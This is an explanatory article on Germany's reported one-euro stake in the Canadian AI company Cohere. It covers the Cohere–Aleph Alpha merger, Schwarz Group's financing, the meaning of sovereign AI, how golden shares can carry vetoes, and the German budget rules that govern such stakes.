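# The German government's stake in the AI company Cohere

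## What has Germany decided about Cohere?

Cohere is a Toronto artificial intelligence company that builds large language models, the kind of software that runs chatbots, and sells them to businesses and governments. On 26 November 2026, the news magazine *Der Spiegel* reported that the German federal government wants to take a stake in Cohere for a symbolic one euro. Germany's digital ministry confirmed the report the same day. The government's purpose is to get the special rights that come with the stake, since one euro buys no meaningful part of the company. The government is also reviewing a larger investment but has not announced a decision.

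### What the ministries have confirmed

Little information about the decision is public. Knauth (2026), in *Deutsch-kanadische Kooperation*, draws on a report by the German news agency dpa and attributes most of what is known to *Der Spiegel* and unnamed ministry spokesmen. *Der Spiegel* reported that the federal finance ministry had approved the one-euro stake and that the stake gives the government far-reaching special rights. The digital ministry then confirmed the report. Knauth cites no statement from the finance ministry itself, so the evidence for its approval is second-hand, though the digital ministry seems to have had little reason to confirm an approval that was never given.

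A spokesman for the digital ministry described the rights as "concrete governance guarantees" that protect the goal of digital sovereignty. He said Cohere has committed to help make Germany more competitive in AI and to secure jobs, research and development, and investment in the country. Neither the government nor the company has published the wording, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether the promise to secure jobs means, for example, a fixed headcount in Heidelberg for ten years or only a statement of good intentions.

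The finance ministry's approval allows the purchase but does not complete it. By 5 December 2026, no announcement had appeared that Cohere had issued the share or that the government held it. The headline of Knauth's article puts the purchase in the present tense, as does *1-Euro-Beteiligung* (2026), an article on the financial site FinanzNachrichten. Knauth's first sentence uses *will sich beteiligen* ("intends to take a stake"), which fits the known facts better. Canada had already acquired its own, far more expensive stake by 1 November, when Trinh (2026) wrote about it in *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI*.

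Accounts of the larger German investment also differ. *Bund prüft größere Beteiligung an KI-Anbieter Cohere* (2026) reports that the government intends to examine a bigger commitment, while *1-Euro-Beteiligung* reports that the examination is already under way. Knauth cites a ministry spokesman as saying that the government is currently examining a further option. The spokesman attributed the review to the *Bundesregierung*, the federal government as a whole, and named no single ministry. The news came from the digital ministry, but that does not establish that it is conducting the review. The government has not disclosed which ministry is leading the review, nor given a sum or a date.

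### Who is involved

Cohere started in 2019, and Aidan Gomez, one of its founders, runs it. BDC, a development bank owned by the Canadian state, invested in Cohere in 2025. Its portfolio page *Cohere* describes the business as language models and applications for enterprises, which customers in regulated industries can run privately and adapt to their needs. Knauth lists the fields as public administration, finance, defence, energy, telecommunications and health care. Cohere is seeking corporate customers rather than the mass market, as Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Künstliche Intelligenz* reported in October 2026, so most people who use AI every day have never used a Cohere product.

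Cohere's ties to the government of Canada, its home country, are older than its ties to the German government. Canada signed a memorandum of understanding with Cohere in August 2025. *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence* (Government of Canada, 2025) presents the agreement as a way to build up the country's AI industry and the government's own AI services. On 5 December 2025, Cohere first appeared in the Bundestag's lobby register (2026), a public list of organisations that lobby the German parliament or government. In its entry, the company declared no public grants above €10,000 for that year.

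People now call Cohere Canadian-German because it agreed in April 2026 to buy Aleph Alpha, an AI company from Heidelberg. Many first saw Aleph Alpha as Germany's answer to OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, but it gave up developing large language models and turned to specialised applications for businesses, Mukherjee and Pasquini reported that month. The two companies call the deal a merger, while the news agency dpa describes it as effectively a takeover.

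The third company is Schwarz Group, which owns the retailers Lidl and Kaufland and, according to Mukherjee and Ersen (2026), was a major shareholder in Aleph Alpha. The group committed €500 million to Cohere, while the German state has so far promised one euro. *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026), from the group's technology arm, Schwarz Digits, calls the group's commitment "structured financing", a loose term that can cover ordinary shares, loans, or money that arrives in stages.

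The main figure on the government's side is Karsten Wildberger, the federal digital minister and a member of the Christian Democrats (CDU). In April he helped present the Aleph Alpha deal in Berlin with Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, and told the audience that Canada was a friend, not only a partner, according to heise online's *AI Collaboration*. The finance ministry manages the federal budget, and other ministries need its consent before the federal government buys a stake in a company.

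### What a stake is, and what one euro buys

Equity is ownership of a company, divided into shares. Shareholders have a claim on a fraction of the company's profits and of the proceeds if someone buys it, and they usually have votes in the same proportion. A state that gives a company a grant or signs a purchase contract with it gets none of these rights.

The German government's first reported offer was to be a customer. In April 2026 the business newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported that Berlin would be willing to become a key customer of a combined Cohere and Aleph Alpha, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Canada’s Cohere, Germany’s Aleph Alpha in merger talks, Handelsblatt reports* (2026). A customer can write conditions into a contract and take its business elsewhere, but it has no say in whether the owners sell the company to a buyer in California. A shareholder normally has some say, and one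 with special rights may have a great deal. Berlin could be both a customer and a shareholder, and nothing suggests that it has dropped the idea of being a customer.

Cohere's shares do not trade on a stock exchange, so the company raises money in funding rounds. In a round, a company creates new shares and sells them to a group of investors at a negotiated price. The money goes to the company, not to its existing owners. Investors label rounds by letter, and Cohere is in its Series E. Cohere (2026) has set a target of C$7 billion for this round and describes it as the largest private capital raise in Canadian history. A round can have several "closes", dates on which a group of investors commits its money. The first close of the Series E came on 29 October 2026, the day Canada announced its investment of up to C$1.6 billion (Rieger 2026, *Canada to invest $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere*).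 More investors can join at later closes. The German government has not said whether a bigger investment, if it makes one, would be part of this round.

The price in a round implies a value for the whole company, and there are two ways to state it. The pre-money valuation is what the investors agree the company is worth before their money arrives. The post-money valuation is that figure plus the new money. Take an invented company with a pre-money valuation of 8 billion that raises 2 billion:

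- post-money valuation = 8 billion + 2 billion = 10 billion
- new investors' share = 2 billion ÷ 10 billion = 20%

Dividing by the pre-money figure is a common mistake and would give 25%. The older owners keep all their shares, but those shares are now a smaller part of the total, which is called dilution. A founder who held 10% before the round holds 8% after it. This doesn't necessarily make the founder poorer, since 10% of 8 billion and 8% of 10 billion are both 800 million.

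Canada's C$1.6 billion is about 23% of the C$7 billion that Cohere hopes to raise, but it will buy a smaller share of the company, because the post-money valuation includes the company's value before the round as well as the new money. The valuations also deserve some caution because they usually come from multiplying the price of the newest shares by the total number of shares, even though the newest shares often carry better terms, such as a right to be paid first if someone buys the company cheaply.

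At a valuation of 10 billion euros, one euro at the ordinary price would buy one ten-billionth of the company. A stake that small will earn a negligible return, and its ordinary votes, if it has any, will never decide anything. Whatever Germany gains must therefore come from special rights attached to the share. Unlike a percentage stake, such rights usually do not shrink when the company issues more shares, so a large funding round would leave them intact. It is not known whether the German terms work this way.

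### What "sovereign AI" means

Both governments and both companies justify these deals in the name of "sovereign AI", which usually means AI that a state or an organisation can run and control without depending on a foreign supplier or foreign law. People disagree about how much that requires. Some buyers are satisfied if their data stay in a data centre inside the country. Others want a supplier beyond the reach of American courts, because an American company must obey those courts wherever its machines are. A stricter view is that a customer is sovereign only if it could carry on after the supplier went bankrupt or changed sides, which means having the model on its own machines.

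*Digitale Souveränität und große Sprachmodelle in der Bundesverwaltung*, a study of language models in the federal administration on the digital ministry's website, lists three goals, which are being able to switch suppliers, being able to shape the technology, and having influence over suppliers. These goals are useful for judging the one-euro stake. Special rights in Cohere plainly serve the goal of influence, but they do little to help the government switch suppliers. Part-ownership of one supplier could even give officials a reason to stay with it when a better one comes along. Research jobs in Germany may help the country shape the technology, depending on what the researchers work on.

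Cohere's head office is in Toronto, which makes it a foreign supplier to Germany. Its technology is meant to work independently of the big American data centre operators, as Knauth notes, but relying on it would still leave Germany dependent on a foreign company. The two governments have dealt with this by stretching the idea of sovereignty to cover trusted partners as well as the nation itself, and they did so in writing before the companies announced their deal.

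### From the Digital Alliance to the one-euro stake

The first text is the Canada–Germany Digital Alliance of December 2025. Solomon and Wildberger agreed to work together on AI (including large language models), digital infrastructure and quantum technology, and to follow up with a joint declaration on AI. The firmest commitment was a joint call for proposals on quantum technologies in January 2026, led by Canada's National Research Council and the German research ministry. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany deepen their collaboration on advanced technologies* (2025), the ministers also stressed the importance of growing "commercial champions capable of competing globally".

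The promised declaration followed in February 2026, at the Munich Security Conference. The two countries pledged to expand secure computing infrastructure, speed up AI research and its commercial use, and train more specialists. They also launched the Sovereign Technology Alliance, a platform for working with trusted partners to build sovereign AI and reduce dependence on others' technology. The declaration is one of intent, and Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) contains no sum of money and no mention of Cohere or Aleph Alpha. The agreements gave Germany a reason to treat a Canadian company almost as one of its own, though they did not oblige it to buy anything. When the merger came, Wildberger welcomed it as the birth of a "global AI champion", much the same language as in December.

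The main steps were these:

- **5 December 2025:** Cohere enters the Bundestag's lobby register.
- **8 December 2025:** Canada and Germany launch the Digital Alliance in Montréal.
- **14 February 2026:** The two governments sign the joint declaration on AI and launch the Sovereign Technology Alliance in Munich.
- **9 April 2026:** *Handelsblatt* reports merger talks between Cohere and Aleph Alpha, with Berlin's support.
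- **24 April 2026:** The companies announce their plan to merge, and Schwarz Group commits €500 million.
- **16 September 2026:** Cohere and Aleph Alpha announce a signed merger agreement, subject to regulators' approval.
- **29 October 2026:** Cohere's Series E has its first close, and Canada announces up to C$1.6 billion.
- **26 November 2026:** *Der Spiegel* reports the one-euro stake, and the digital ministry confirms it.

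Cohere's September signing with Aleph Alpha may explain the November stake. Cohere announced the signing at the All In conference, according to *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal* (Potter, 2026). Germany was the conference's country of the year, as Canada had promised in the February announcement. In its release that day, Cohere (2026) renewed its commitment to invest in both home countries and offered "unique governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty". Ten weeks later, the digital ministry described the one-euro stake in nearly the same terms. The stake probably gives legal form to guarantees that Cohere had already agreed to when it signed the merger, although neither side has confirmed this.

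## How did the German company Aleph Alpha come to join Cohere?

Jonas Andrulis, formerly of Apple, and Samuel Weinbach, formerly of the consultancy Deloitte, founded Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg in 2019, the same year Cohere started. In April 2022 they released Luminous, a model that could handle text and images in five languages. ChatGPT appeared seven months later, and governments began looking for AI companies of their own. In *This German startup is Europe’s best hope for developing AI advancement* (Bergen, 2024), Aleph Alpha's first investor, Ludwig Ensthaler, says that this attention "needed a target" and that Aleph Alpha was it.

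Andrulis soon met Olaf Scholz, then chancellor, and appeared in public with Robert Habeck, then economics minister, to promote "AI made in Europe". In November 2023 Habeck stood next to him as he announced more than $500 million in new funding. *Handelsblatt* put Andrulis, whose company had around 60 employees, on its cover and wrote that all of Europe should hope he succeeded. Ensthaler recalled looking twice at the cover and wondering whether it was a joke.

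### How much of the 2023 money was equity

In its release Aleph Alpha described the $500 million as a Series B round, led by Schwarz Group, Bosch Ventures and Ipai, an AI innovation park. Readers would normally take that to mean that investors had bought shares for that sum. The journalist Thomas Knüwer doubted it, and in July 2024 the company gave a breakdown, which appears in The Decoder's *German AI startup Aleph Alpha breaks down $500 million investment package* (2024):

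| Part of the package | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Equity (money for new shares) | €110 million | 23% |
| Research funding | €300 million | 64% |
| Order commitments | €60 million | 13% |
| Total | €470 million | 100% |

The research funding was a ten-year grant from the Dieter Schwarz Foundation, which the billionaire behind Schwarz Group set up. It went to a separate company, Aleph Alpha Research, which belonged to the non-profit IPAI Foundation. Aleph Alpha held an exclusive licence to sell the results. The order commitments were promises by investors to buy Aleph Alpha's products, which would usually be counted as sales. That left the company with €110 million to spend as it liked, which was respectable for a German startup but small for a company trying to keep up with OpenAI.

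Aleph Alpha never disclosed its valuation in the round, and estimates differ widely. A source with access to the term sheet told Knüwer that investors got about 20% of the shares for about $100 million, which implies a valuation of $500 million to $625 million. The Next Web's *Cohere and Aleph Alpha announce merger in Berlin* gives around €2.7 billion. At that valuation, €110 million would have bought only 4% of the company, far less than the share Knüwer's source reported, so the lower estimate is more likely to be right.

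### The retreat from large models

Despite the publicity, Aleph Alpha's sales in 2023 were less than €1 million, against a projected €5.9 million, according to documents that Bloomberg saw. A month after Aleph Alpha's announcement, the French company Mistral raised €385 million and then released a series of models, while Luminous received no notable updates. People close to Aleph Alpha blamed slow decisions and the pressures of being a national champion. The company had also turned down a financing offer from the chipmaker Intel, and Andrulis had concentrated on German customers even though some colleagues wanted to expand abroad. By September 2024, Germany accounted for 90 to 95% of its business.

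Around the end of August 2024, the company changed course and made PhariaAI its main product. PhariaAI is software that lets companies and public authorities use AI models from any developer. "Just having an European LLM is not sufficient as a business model," Andrulis told Bergen. Aleph Alpha still planned to build language models and only stopped trying to outdo OpenAI and Meta, so the Reuters report that it abandoned large models slightly overstates the change. An early PhariaAI customer was the state administration of Baden-Württemberg, Aleph Alpha's home state. Part of the administration's system ran on Aleph Alpha's model and another part on one of Mistral's.

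The new strategy brought in revenue but no profit. The group's figures come from Aleph Alpha's *Konzernbilanz zum 31. Dezember 2025*, its consolidated accounts:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | €31.0 million | €41.5 million |
| Wages and salaries | €11.5 million | €27.7 million |
| Net loss | €2.1 million | €34.1 million |
| Cash in the bank at year end | €92.8 million | €67.8 million |

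The company had told investors to expect revenue of €20 million in 2024 and €70 million in 2025. It beat the first target and missed the second by about 40%. The 2024 loss was small partly because the company had €9.5 million of "other operating income", which almost disappeared the next year. Some of the revenue may also have come from orders the investors had committed to place, but the accounts don't list these separately. At the rate the company used cash in 2025, it had enough for just under three years, which gave it time to find a partner but left far too little money to go back to training large models.

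### Schwarz Group moves in

Schwarz Group held around 20% of Aleph Alpha through Schwarz Digits and gained more and more say over strategy and staff, according to The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha*. In July 2025, Aleph Alpha made Reto Spörri co-chief executive alongside Andrulis (Aleph Alpha, 2025). Spörri had run the online business of Lidl, one of Schwarz's two retail chains. Ilhan Scheer joined from the consultancy Accenture as chief growth officer at the same time.

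Andrulis gave up his management post that October. Aleph Alpha announced that he would chair its board, but he never did. "It hurts to leave the company behind," he told the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*, as quoted in heise online's *Schwarz Group secures more power at Aleph Alpha*. He was still the largest shareholder, with 28%. Spörri and Scheer now ran the company together, and in January 2026 they announced plans to cut 50 of its 350 jobs, according to Eurofound, an EU agency that tracks restructuring.

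Later that month Schwarz Group (2026) announced that it intended to buy Bosch Ventures' shares as well, and called itself a long-term "anchor investor". When the talks with Cohere became public in April, one of the two chief executives came from Schwarz, and Schwarz was adding to its stake while another large German investor sold. Andrulis, the founder, held more shares than Schwarz, at least before the Bosch purchase, but he no longer had a role in running the company, so Schwarz was the shareholder whose support a buyer most needed.

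### The terms announced in April 2026

Cohere and Aleph Alpha announced their plan to combine in Berlin on 24 April 2026 and did not disclose a price. *Handelsblatt* reported that Cohere's shareholders would get about 90% of the combined company and Aleph Alpha's about 10% (cited in Mukherjee and Pasquini, 24 April 2026). *Handelsblatt* and the *Financial Times* put the combined company's value at around $20 billion. Neither company has confirmed the split or the value.

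If both reports are right, Aleph Alpha's owners were to receive shares worth about $2 billion. Whether that was a good price depends on the company's value in 2023, which is disputed. If Knüwer's figure of $500 million to $625 million is correct, the company's value had grown three to four times in under three years, a period in which it dropped its main ambition and lost its founder. The owners lost roughly a third if it was worth €2.7 billion (about $3 billion), as The Next Web reported.

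Cohere had revenue of about $240 million in 2025, and Aleph Alpha had the equivalent of about $50 million. Aleph Alpha therefore brought roughly a sixth of the joint revenue, but its owners got a tenth of the shares. That discount seems reasonable, because Aleph Alpha was losing money and had possibly been selling to its own investors.

The $20 billion figure calls for more caution. Investors had valued Cohere at $6.8 billion in August 2025. For its 90% to be worth $18 billion eight months later, its value must have more than doubled, and no investor had yet paid that price when the newspapers reported it. Aleph Alpha's owners were getting only shares in a private company, which they could not readily sell.

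### What "structured financing" can mean

Schwarz Group's €500 million was separate from the exchange of shares. In April, Schwarz Digits wrote that the group's companies "intend to back" Cohere's Series E as lead investor with a "structured financing commitment". A lead investor usually negotiates the terms that the other investors in a round accept. Schwarz Digits did not explain the structure, and possible structures differ considerably in what Schwarz would receive and what Cohere would give up.

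One common structure is preferred shares, whose holders get their money back before ordinary shareholders do. Suppose an investor pays €500 million for 5% of a company valued at €10 billion, and someone later buys the whole company for €2 billion. With ordinary shares, the investor gets 5% of the proceeds, or €100 million. With preferred shares, the investor recovers the full €500 million and the other owners share the rest.

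Another possibility is a convertible loan, which turns into shares at a later date or event, often at a discount to the price other investors pay. Until then, the lender has no votes and the loan doesn't dilute the existing owners' stakes. If the loan never converts, the company has to repay it, which can be worse for a young company than dilution. A third possibility is payment in instalments, each dependent on a condition such as completing the merger or meeting a sales target. Cohere might then receive less than the full €500 million.

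The €500 million may not all be cash for shares. Schwarz Group also helped lead Aleph Alpha's 2023 funding round, and less than a quarter of the sum announced then turned out to be equity. However, Rolf Schumann, co-head of Schwarz Digits, in April described computing capacity and cloud services as contributions on top of the €500 million, according to heise online. That suggests the €500 million is money rather than cloud credits.

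Schwarz has commercial reasons for the investment. It is trying to build its cloud service, STACKIT, into what *Cohere’s Aleph Alpha deal sets the stage* (Hemmadi, 2026) calls the Amazon Web Services of Europe. A cloud service needs customers who use a lot of computing power, which AI requires. Cohere plans to sell its sovereign offering on STACKIT, so a German ministry that buys a Cohere model there would also be paying Schwarz for the servers. Schwarz also uses Aleph Alpha's tools throughout its own operations and would rather not depend on American or Chinese suppliers for such tools. Schumann named German industry as the next market and wants specialised models for it.

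The merger also rescued Schwarz's investment in Aleph Alpha, which was going badly. Schwarz's stake of around 20%, before any shares from Bosch, would become about 2% of the combined company if all of Aleph Alpha's shareholders got the same terms, but the combined company has much better prospects. According to heise online, the deal would probably not have happened without Schwarz Digits, and the sequence of events since July 2025 fits that view.

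### A merger in name, a takeover in practice

The news agency dpa calls the deal a de facto takeover, though the companies say "merger" or "join forces". It does so because Cohere's owners get nine tenths of the shares, the combined company keeps Cohere's name, and Cohere's founder remains chief executive. In a merger of equals, the two sets of owners usually end up with comparable stakes and divide the top posts between them. A person familiar with the deal also told the Canadian technology site BetaKit in April that Cohere was buying Aleph Alpha. Calling the deal a merger was politically useful, since two ministers had come to Berlin to celebrate a partnership, and headlines about a Canadian company buying Germany's AI hope would have been awkward for the German minister.

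Aleph Alpha still had things that Cohere wanted. Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, named its experience with small language models, its work on European languages and its access to European authorities. A small language model has fewer parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, so it stores less information than a large one. But it costs less to run and can fit on a customer's own machines, which suits an office that is not allowed to send its files to an outside data centre. The German military already used Aleph Alpha's technology, and a newcomer from Toronto could have spent years trying to win such a customer.

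Cohere may have wanted Aleph Alpha's staff more than its software. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, told Hemmadi that the company needs local engineers to adapt its systems to each client, and that buying a team was "just a much faster way to scale" in the region. Asked whether Cohere would keep Aleph Alpha's technology, she said it was too early to tell and that the two firms would spend months going through the code. That answer is uncomfortable for the German government, which wants research to stay in the country, because Cohere could keep Aleph Alpha's staff and customers but drop its models.

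Cohere had general-purpose models, several times Aleph Alpha's revenue, customers such as Royal Bank of Canada and Fujitsu, and investors willing to put in more money. Their money solved the most pressing problem for Aleph Alpha, which had less than €70 million in the bank.

### The agreement of 16 September 2026

In April the companies announced a plan to combine. On 16 September they signed what Cohere calls a "definitive business combination agreement", which binds both sides to complete the deal once its conditions are met. The combined company will be called Cohere and employ more than 1,000 people.

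Germany's position in the company had improved since the spring. In April the plan was to keep the headquarters in Toronto, but the September plan adds a second headquarters in Berlin and keeps Aleph Alpha's Heidelberg office as a research centre. Gomez stays chief executive. On the day the deal closes, Scheer is to become chief operating officer and Weinbach, the remaining founder, chief research officer. Cohere also promised governance safeguards.

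These gains are real but easy to overrate. A second headquarters does not change where the parent company is incorporated or which country's company law governs it, and the board can later move that headquarters. The research post looks more valuable because its holder has a large say in which projects go to Heidelberg and which to Toronto. But Weinbach can resign, or Gomez can replace him. Without some further guarantee, Germany would depend on the goodwill of managers who answer mostly to Cohere's existing shareholders.

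### The approvals and Berlin's leverage

In April the companies made the deal subject to approval by shareholders and "competent authorities". By September Cohere was mentioning only "final regulatory approvals", without naming the regulators. Under German law, these approvals could involve merger control, investment screening or both.

German merger control, which protects competition, generally applies only when the companies involved have combined worldwide sales above €500 million. Cohere and Aleph Alpha together had about half that in 2025, so the competition authority may not be able to review the deal unless Schwarz Group's role means the retailer's far larger sales also count.

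Germany's economics ministry can review Cohere's purchase of Aleph Alpha on security grounds because Cohere is Canadian and is taking over the whole company. The ministry can examine any deal in which a buyer from outside the EU and the European Free Trade Association acquires 25% or more of the votes in a German company. The threshold is 10% or 20% for a list of sensitive activities, which includes some kinds of AI, such as systems that can be used for cyberattacks or surveillance. A buyer must report a deal involving a listed activity and may not complete it before the ministry clears it. Whether Aleph Alpha's products are on the list is not public.

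If the ministry finds a likely threat to public order or security, it can impose conditions or, with the consent of the federal government, prohibit the purchase. It can also settle the matter by contract with the buyer. Most of the ministry's leverage comes from the possibility of delay. Aleph Alpha's cash fell by about €2 million a month in 2025, and neither its staff nor its customers can plan properly while a review is open. Companies in that position often offer commitments to get a decision sooner.

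The German government's bargaining position was weaker than its legal powers suggest, though. The legal test is security, and a ministry that blocked a deal over research jobs in Heidelberg would risk losing in court. Canada is also a NATO ally, and Wildberger had publicly welcomed the merger five months before the companies signed. If the government had stopped the merger, Germany would have been left with a loss-making company and no obvious second buyer. The government could probably influence the terms and the timing, but a threat to forbid the deal would have been hard to believe.

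The deal had probably not closed by the end of November. Riehl (2026), in *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*, reported in September that the companies expected to complete it later in the year. On 26 November, dpa still described the merger as agreed and did not mention completion. Until the deal closes, Aleph Alpha remains a separate company with its own shareholders, and "Canadian-German" describes Cohere as it will be after the merger.

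No known source links the government's one-euro share to any approval of the merger. The only approval that *Deutsch-kanadische Kooperation* mentions, from the finance ministry, allows the government to buy the share and has nothing to do with screening Cohere. The share may still have been a condition of clearing the merger, since the timing fits, and promises about jobs, research and investment are the kind of thing a government asks for when a foreign buyer needs its consent. But the government may equally have negotiated for the share as a future customer, or Cohere may have offered it to win over public buyers who worry about foreign control.

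## What rights can a one-euro share give a government?

A one-euro share can give a government almost any power the company's other owners agree to, including the power to block a sale of the company. In Cohere's case, the public knows which subjects the German guarantees cover but not their terms.

### What Germany has reportedly obtained

The two public descriptions of the German rights don't quite match. *Der Spiegel*, as relayed by Knauth, wrote of special rights, while the digital ministry's spokesman spoke of guarantees and gave only examples of Cohere's undertakings. A right lets the government act, for instance by refusing its consent to a sale, while an undertaking obliges Cohere to act and leaves the government to complain if it doesn't. Neither description mentions a veto or a seat on the board.

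The undertakings are loosely worded, at least as the spokesman gave them. Cohere must "contribute" (*beitragen*) to Germany's competitiveness in AI, which almost anything it does in Germany would satisfy. It must also "secure" (*sichern*) jobs, research and investment, which can mean either guaranteeing a fixed amount or keeping what is already there. Aleph Alpha announced job cuts in January 2026, so even a promise to keep existing jobs depends on the date used to count them. The spokesman gave no end date either.

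In its September release, Cohere had listed its "unique governance safeguards" separately from its promise to invest in both home countries. Riehl's report on the signing mentioned no special rights for either government.

None of the examples the ministry gave in November is a governance safeguard in the usual sense, which would concern who makes a company's decisions and who can overrule them. The ministry may have used the term for both the investment promises and some undisclosed rights over decisions, or the safeguards may never have been more than the investment promises. The first reading seems more likely because it also explains why *Der Spiegel* wrote of special rights, but no published text confirms either reading.

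Some of the September safeguards may also be obligations to Cohere's customers rather than to a government. In April its finance chief, Francois Chadwick, told Mukherjee and Ersen that the company would commit to working with European infrastructure and maintain Europe's sovereignty requirements. A ministry that buys Cohere's software could put such a promise in its contract without owning a share. The ministry's November list doesn't include infrastructure.

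### How a cheap share can carry a veto

Canadian company law allows a company to have several classes of shares with different rights, as long as its articles, or founding rules, set out those rights. Shares in a Canadian company generally have no face value, so one euro would just be the price Germany paid.

Suppose a company has 100 million ordinary shares. It creates a new class, sells the only share in it to a government for one euro, and adds a rule to its articles that the company may not move its headquarters unless the holders of the new class agree. A proposal to move must then pass two ballots, one of the ordinary shareholders and one of the new class, in which the government is the only voter. Even if every ordinary shareholder votes in favour, the government can block the move, although it owns about a millionth of one percent of the shares.

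Britain often used such shares when it privatised state companies in the 1980s, and they became known as golden shares. It still holds a special £1 share in Rolls-Royce, which makes aircraft engines and submarine reactors. The company's articles of association limit any single foreign shareholding to 15%.

The value of a veto depends on which decisions it covers. A veto over the sale of a company doesn't necessarily cover the sale of its assets, and a veto over moving the headquarters doesn't stop the company from gradually moving its staff while keeping its official headquarters in place. Vetoes are harder to draft for AI companies because a trained model is a set of files that someone can copy in an afternoon, and an exclusive licence to use it can be worth as much as the model itself. A veto over transfers of intellectual property would therefore have to cover licences as well as sales.

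A veto can only block a company's decisions. Germany could use one to keep Cohere from closing the Heidelberg research centre, but not to make it hire anyone there. The government needs a promise from the company for that, which may be why the ministry's examples are promises.

A seat on the board would let Germany take part in decisions before they reach a shareholders' vote. But a Canadian director must act in the company's interests, so a German official on Cohere's board could not simply vote as the minister wished or freely pass confidential papers to Berlin. Some investors settle for an observer, who attends meetings and reads the papers but has no vote. Information rights are weaker still. They require the company to send accounts or give notice of certain plans, so that the holder learns of a possible sale while there is still time to object.

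The strength of all these powers depends on what the government can do if the company ignores them. If the articles forbid a decision without German consent, a court can order the company not to carry it out. If Cohere only breaks a contractual promise, the usual remedy is damages, and the government would find it hard to prove how much money it lost if, for example, 40 researchers moved from Heidelberg to Toronto. Well-drafted agreements deal with this by setting a penalty in advance or giving the government a further right if the company defaults.

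| Power | What Germany could do with it | Status for Cohere |
|---|---|---|
| Special rights of some kind | Depends on the terms | Reported by *Der Spiegel*; content undisclosed |
| Undertakings on competitiveness, jobs, research and investment | Hold Cohere to its promises | Confirmed by the digital ministry; wording undisclosed |
| Veto over a sale of the company | Refuse a buyer or set conditions | Possible, not reported |
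| Veto over moving a headquarters | Keep the Berlin head office | Possible, not reported |
| Veto over transfers of intellectual property | Stop the sale or exclusive licensing of models | Possible, not reported |
| Board or observer seat | Take part in meetings, or follow them | Possible, not reported |
| Information rights | Learn of plans early | Possible, not reported |
| Fixed penalties or other remedies | Make a breach expensive | Possible, not reported |

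Cohere's existing owners would have to cooperate, because creating a new class of shares normally means changing the company's articles, and Canadian law requires two thirds of the votes cast for that. Once the class exists, its holder generally gets a separate vote on any change to its rights, so the other owners couldn't later remove the veto on their own. Companies file their articles with a public registry, so outsiders should eventually be able to read any German rights in Cohere's articles. Cohere and the government could instead put the rights in a side agreement and keep it secret for as long as both wanted.

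It is also unclear which company will issue the share. The reports refer only to a stake in "Cohere". The Bundestag's lobby register lists Cohere Inc., with an address in Toronto, and a share in that company would give Germany a stake in the group's parent. A share in the German subsidiary that now trades as Aleph Alpha would be easier to arrange and would fall under German law. It could protect the Heidelberg centre and the subsidiary's assets, but it would give Germany no say over who buys the parent.

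### Does the stake meet Germany's own budget rules?

Section 65 of the Federal Budget Code (*Bundeshaushaltsordnung*) sets the conditions on which the federal government may buy into a company under private law. It makes no exception for small stakes or foreign companies. Most are conditions the government "should" meet, which in German administrative law means it must meet them unless, in an unusual case, it has a good reason not to.

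The government must have an important interest in the company, which is the easiest condition to argue. When the merger talks became public, heise online's *A political marriage?* described the deal as in Germany's strategic interest. A state that intends to run parts of its administration on one company's software has an obvious interest in who controls that company.

Under the second half of the same condition, which is harder to meet, the government may invest only if it can't achieve its purpose better and more economically in some other way. A contract would cost even less than the one-euro share. If Cohere had promised only to keep jobs and research in Germany, the government could have put that promise in a contract without buying a share. So either the share gives the government something that a contract with Cohere couldn't, such as a veto that binds the other shareholders, or the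 finance ministry was lenient about a very small purchase. The first explanation fits the reports of special rights and is probably right, though a minister might also want the share for its symbolism.

The government's obligation to pay into the company must have a fixed limit. A fully paid share in a limited company meets this requirement because the holder can lose only the purchase price. Germany can therefore lose at most one euro, unless the same agreement commits it to put in money later, and nobody has reported such a clause.

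The government must also obtain adequate influence, "in particular" on the supervisory board or an equivalent body. Less has been published about this requirement than about the others, and nobody has reported a German board seat. The words "in particular" leave room for other kinds of influence, and a veto over the decisions the government cares about would surely count. It is more doubtful that promises about jobs would count, because a government with no vote, board seat or veto could sue over a breach but would have no more influence than a customer with the same right.

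Another condition, which gets less attention, is that the company should prepare its annual accounts and have them audited to the standard that German law sets for large companies, unless other laws prevent this. Germany may therefore have obtained a right to see Cohere's audited figures, if only to satisfy its own budget law. Those figures would be useful to a ministry considering a much larger investment, because Cohere is a private Canadian company and publishes little about its finances.

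Finally, the responsible ministry must get the finance ministry's consent before the government acquires the share, and *Der Spiegel* reports that it has done so. The consent implies that the finance ministry considered the other conditions met or saw grounds for an exception, but it has published no reasoning. A competitor such as Mistral would have trouble getting a court to review the decision, because budget law binds the government internally and generally gives outsiders no legal claim. The federal audit office can review it, though, because it examines how the government handles shareholdings of any size in private companies.

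### The golden share in U.S. Steel

The closest recent model is the US government's single share in U.S. Steel. In January 2025, President Biden blocked the Japanese company Nippon Steel from buying U.S. Steel on national security grounds. President Trump allowed the deal after the companies signed a national security agreement and gave the government one share of a new class in U.S. Steel. Nippon Steel completed the purchase in June 2025 for about $14.9 billion.

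The U.S. government's share in U.S. Steel has almost no economic value but carries extensive rights. Without the president's consent, the company may not move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, change its name, reincorporate abroad, transfer production or jobs out of the United States, or cut the roughly $11 billion that Nippon promised to invest by 2028. The share also limits plant closures and lets the president appoint a director. Trump holds the power of consent while he is in office, after which it passes to the Treasury and Commerce departments.

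In September 2025, three months after the U.S. government received its golden share, U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel at its works in Granite City, Illinois, but keep paying the workers. According to press reports, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that Trump would invoke the share, and U.S. Steel dropped the plan without a formal veto. The episode is good evidence that a single share can change what a company does, and that a government may use one to keep a factory running even when the share's stated purpose was national security.

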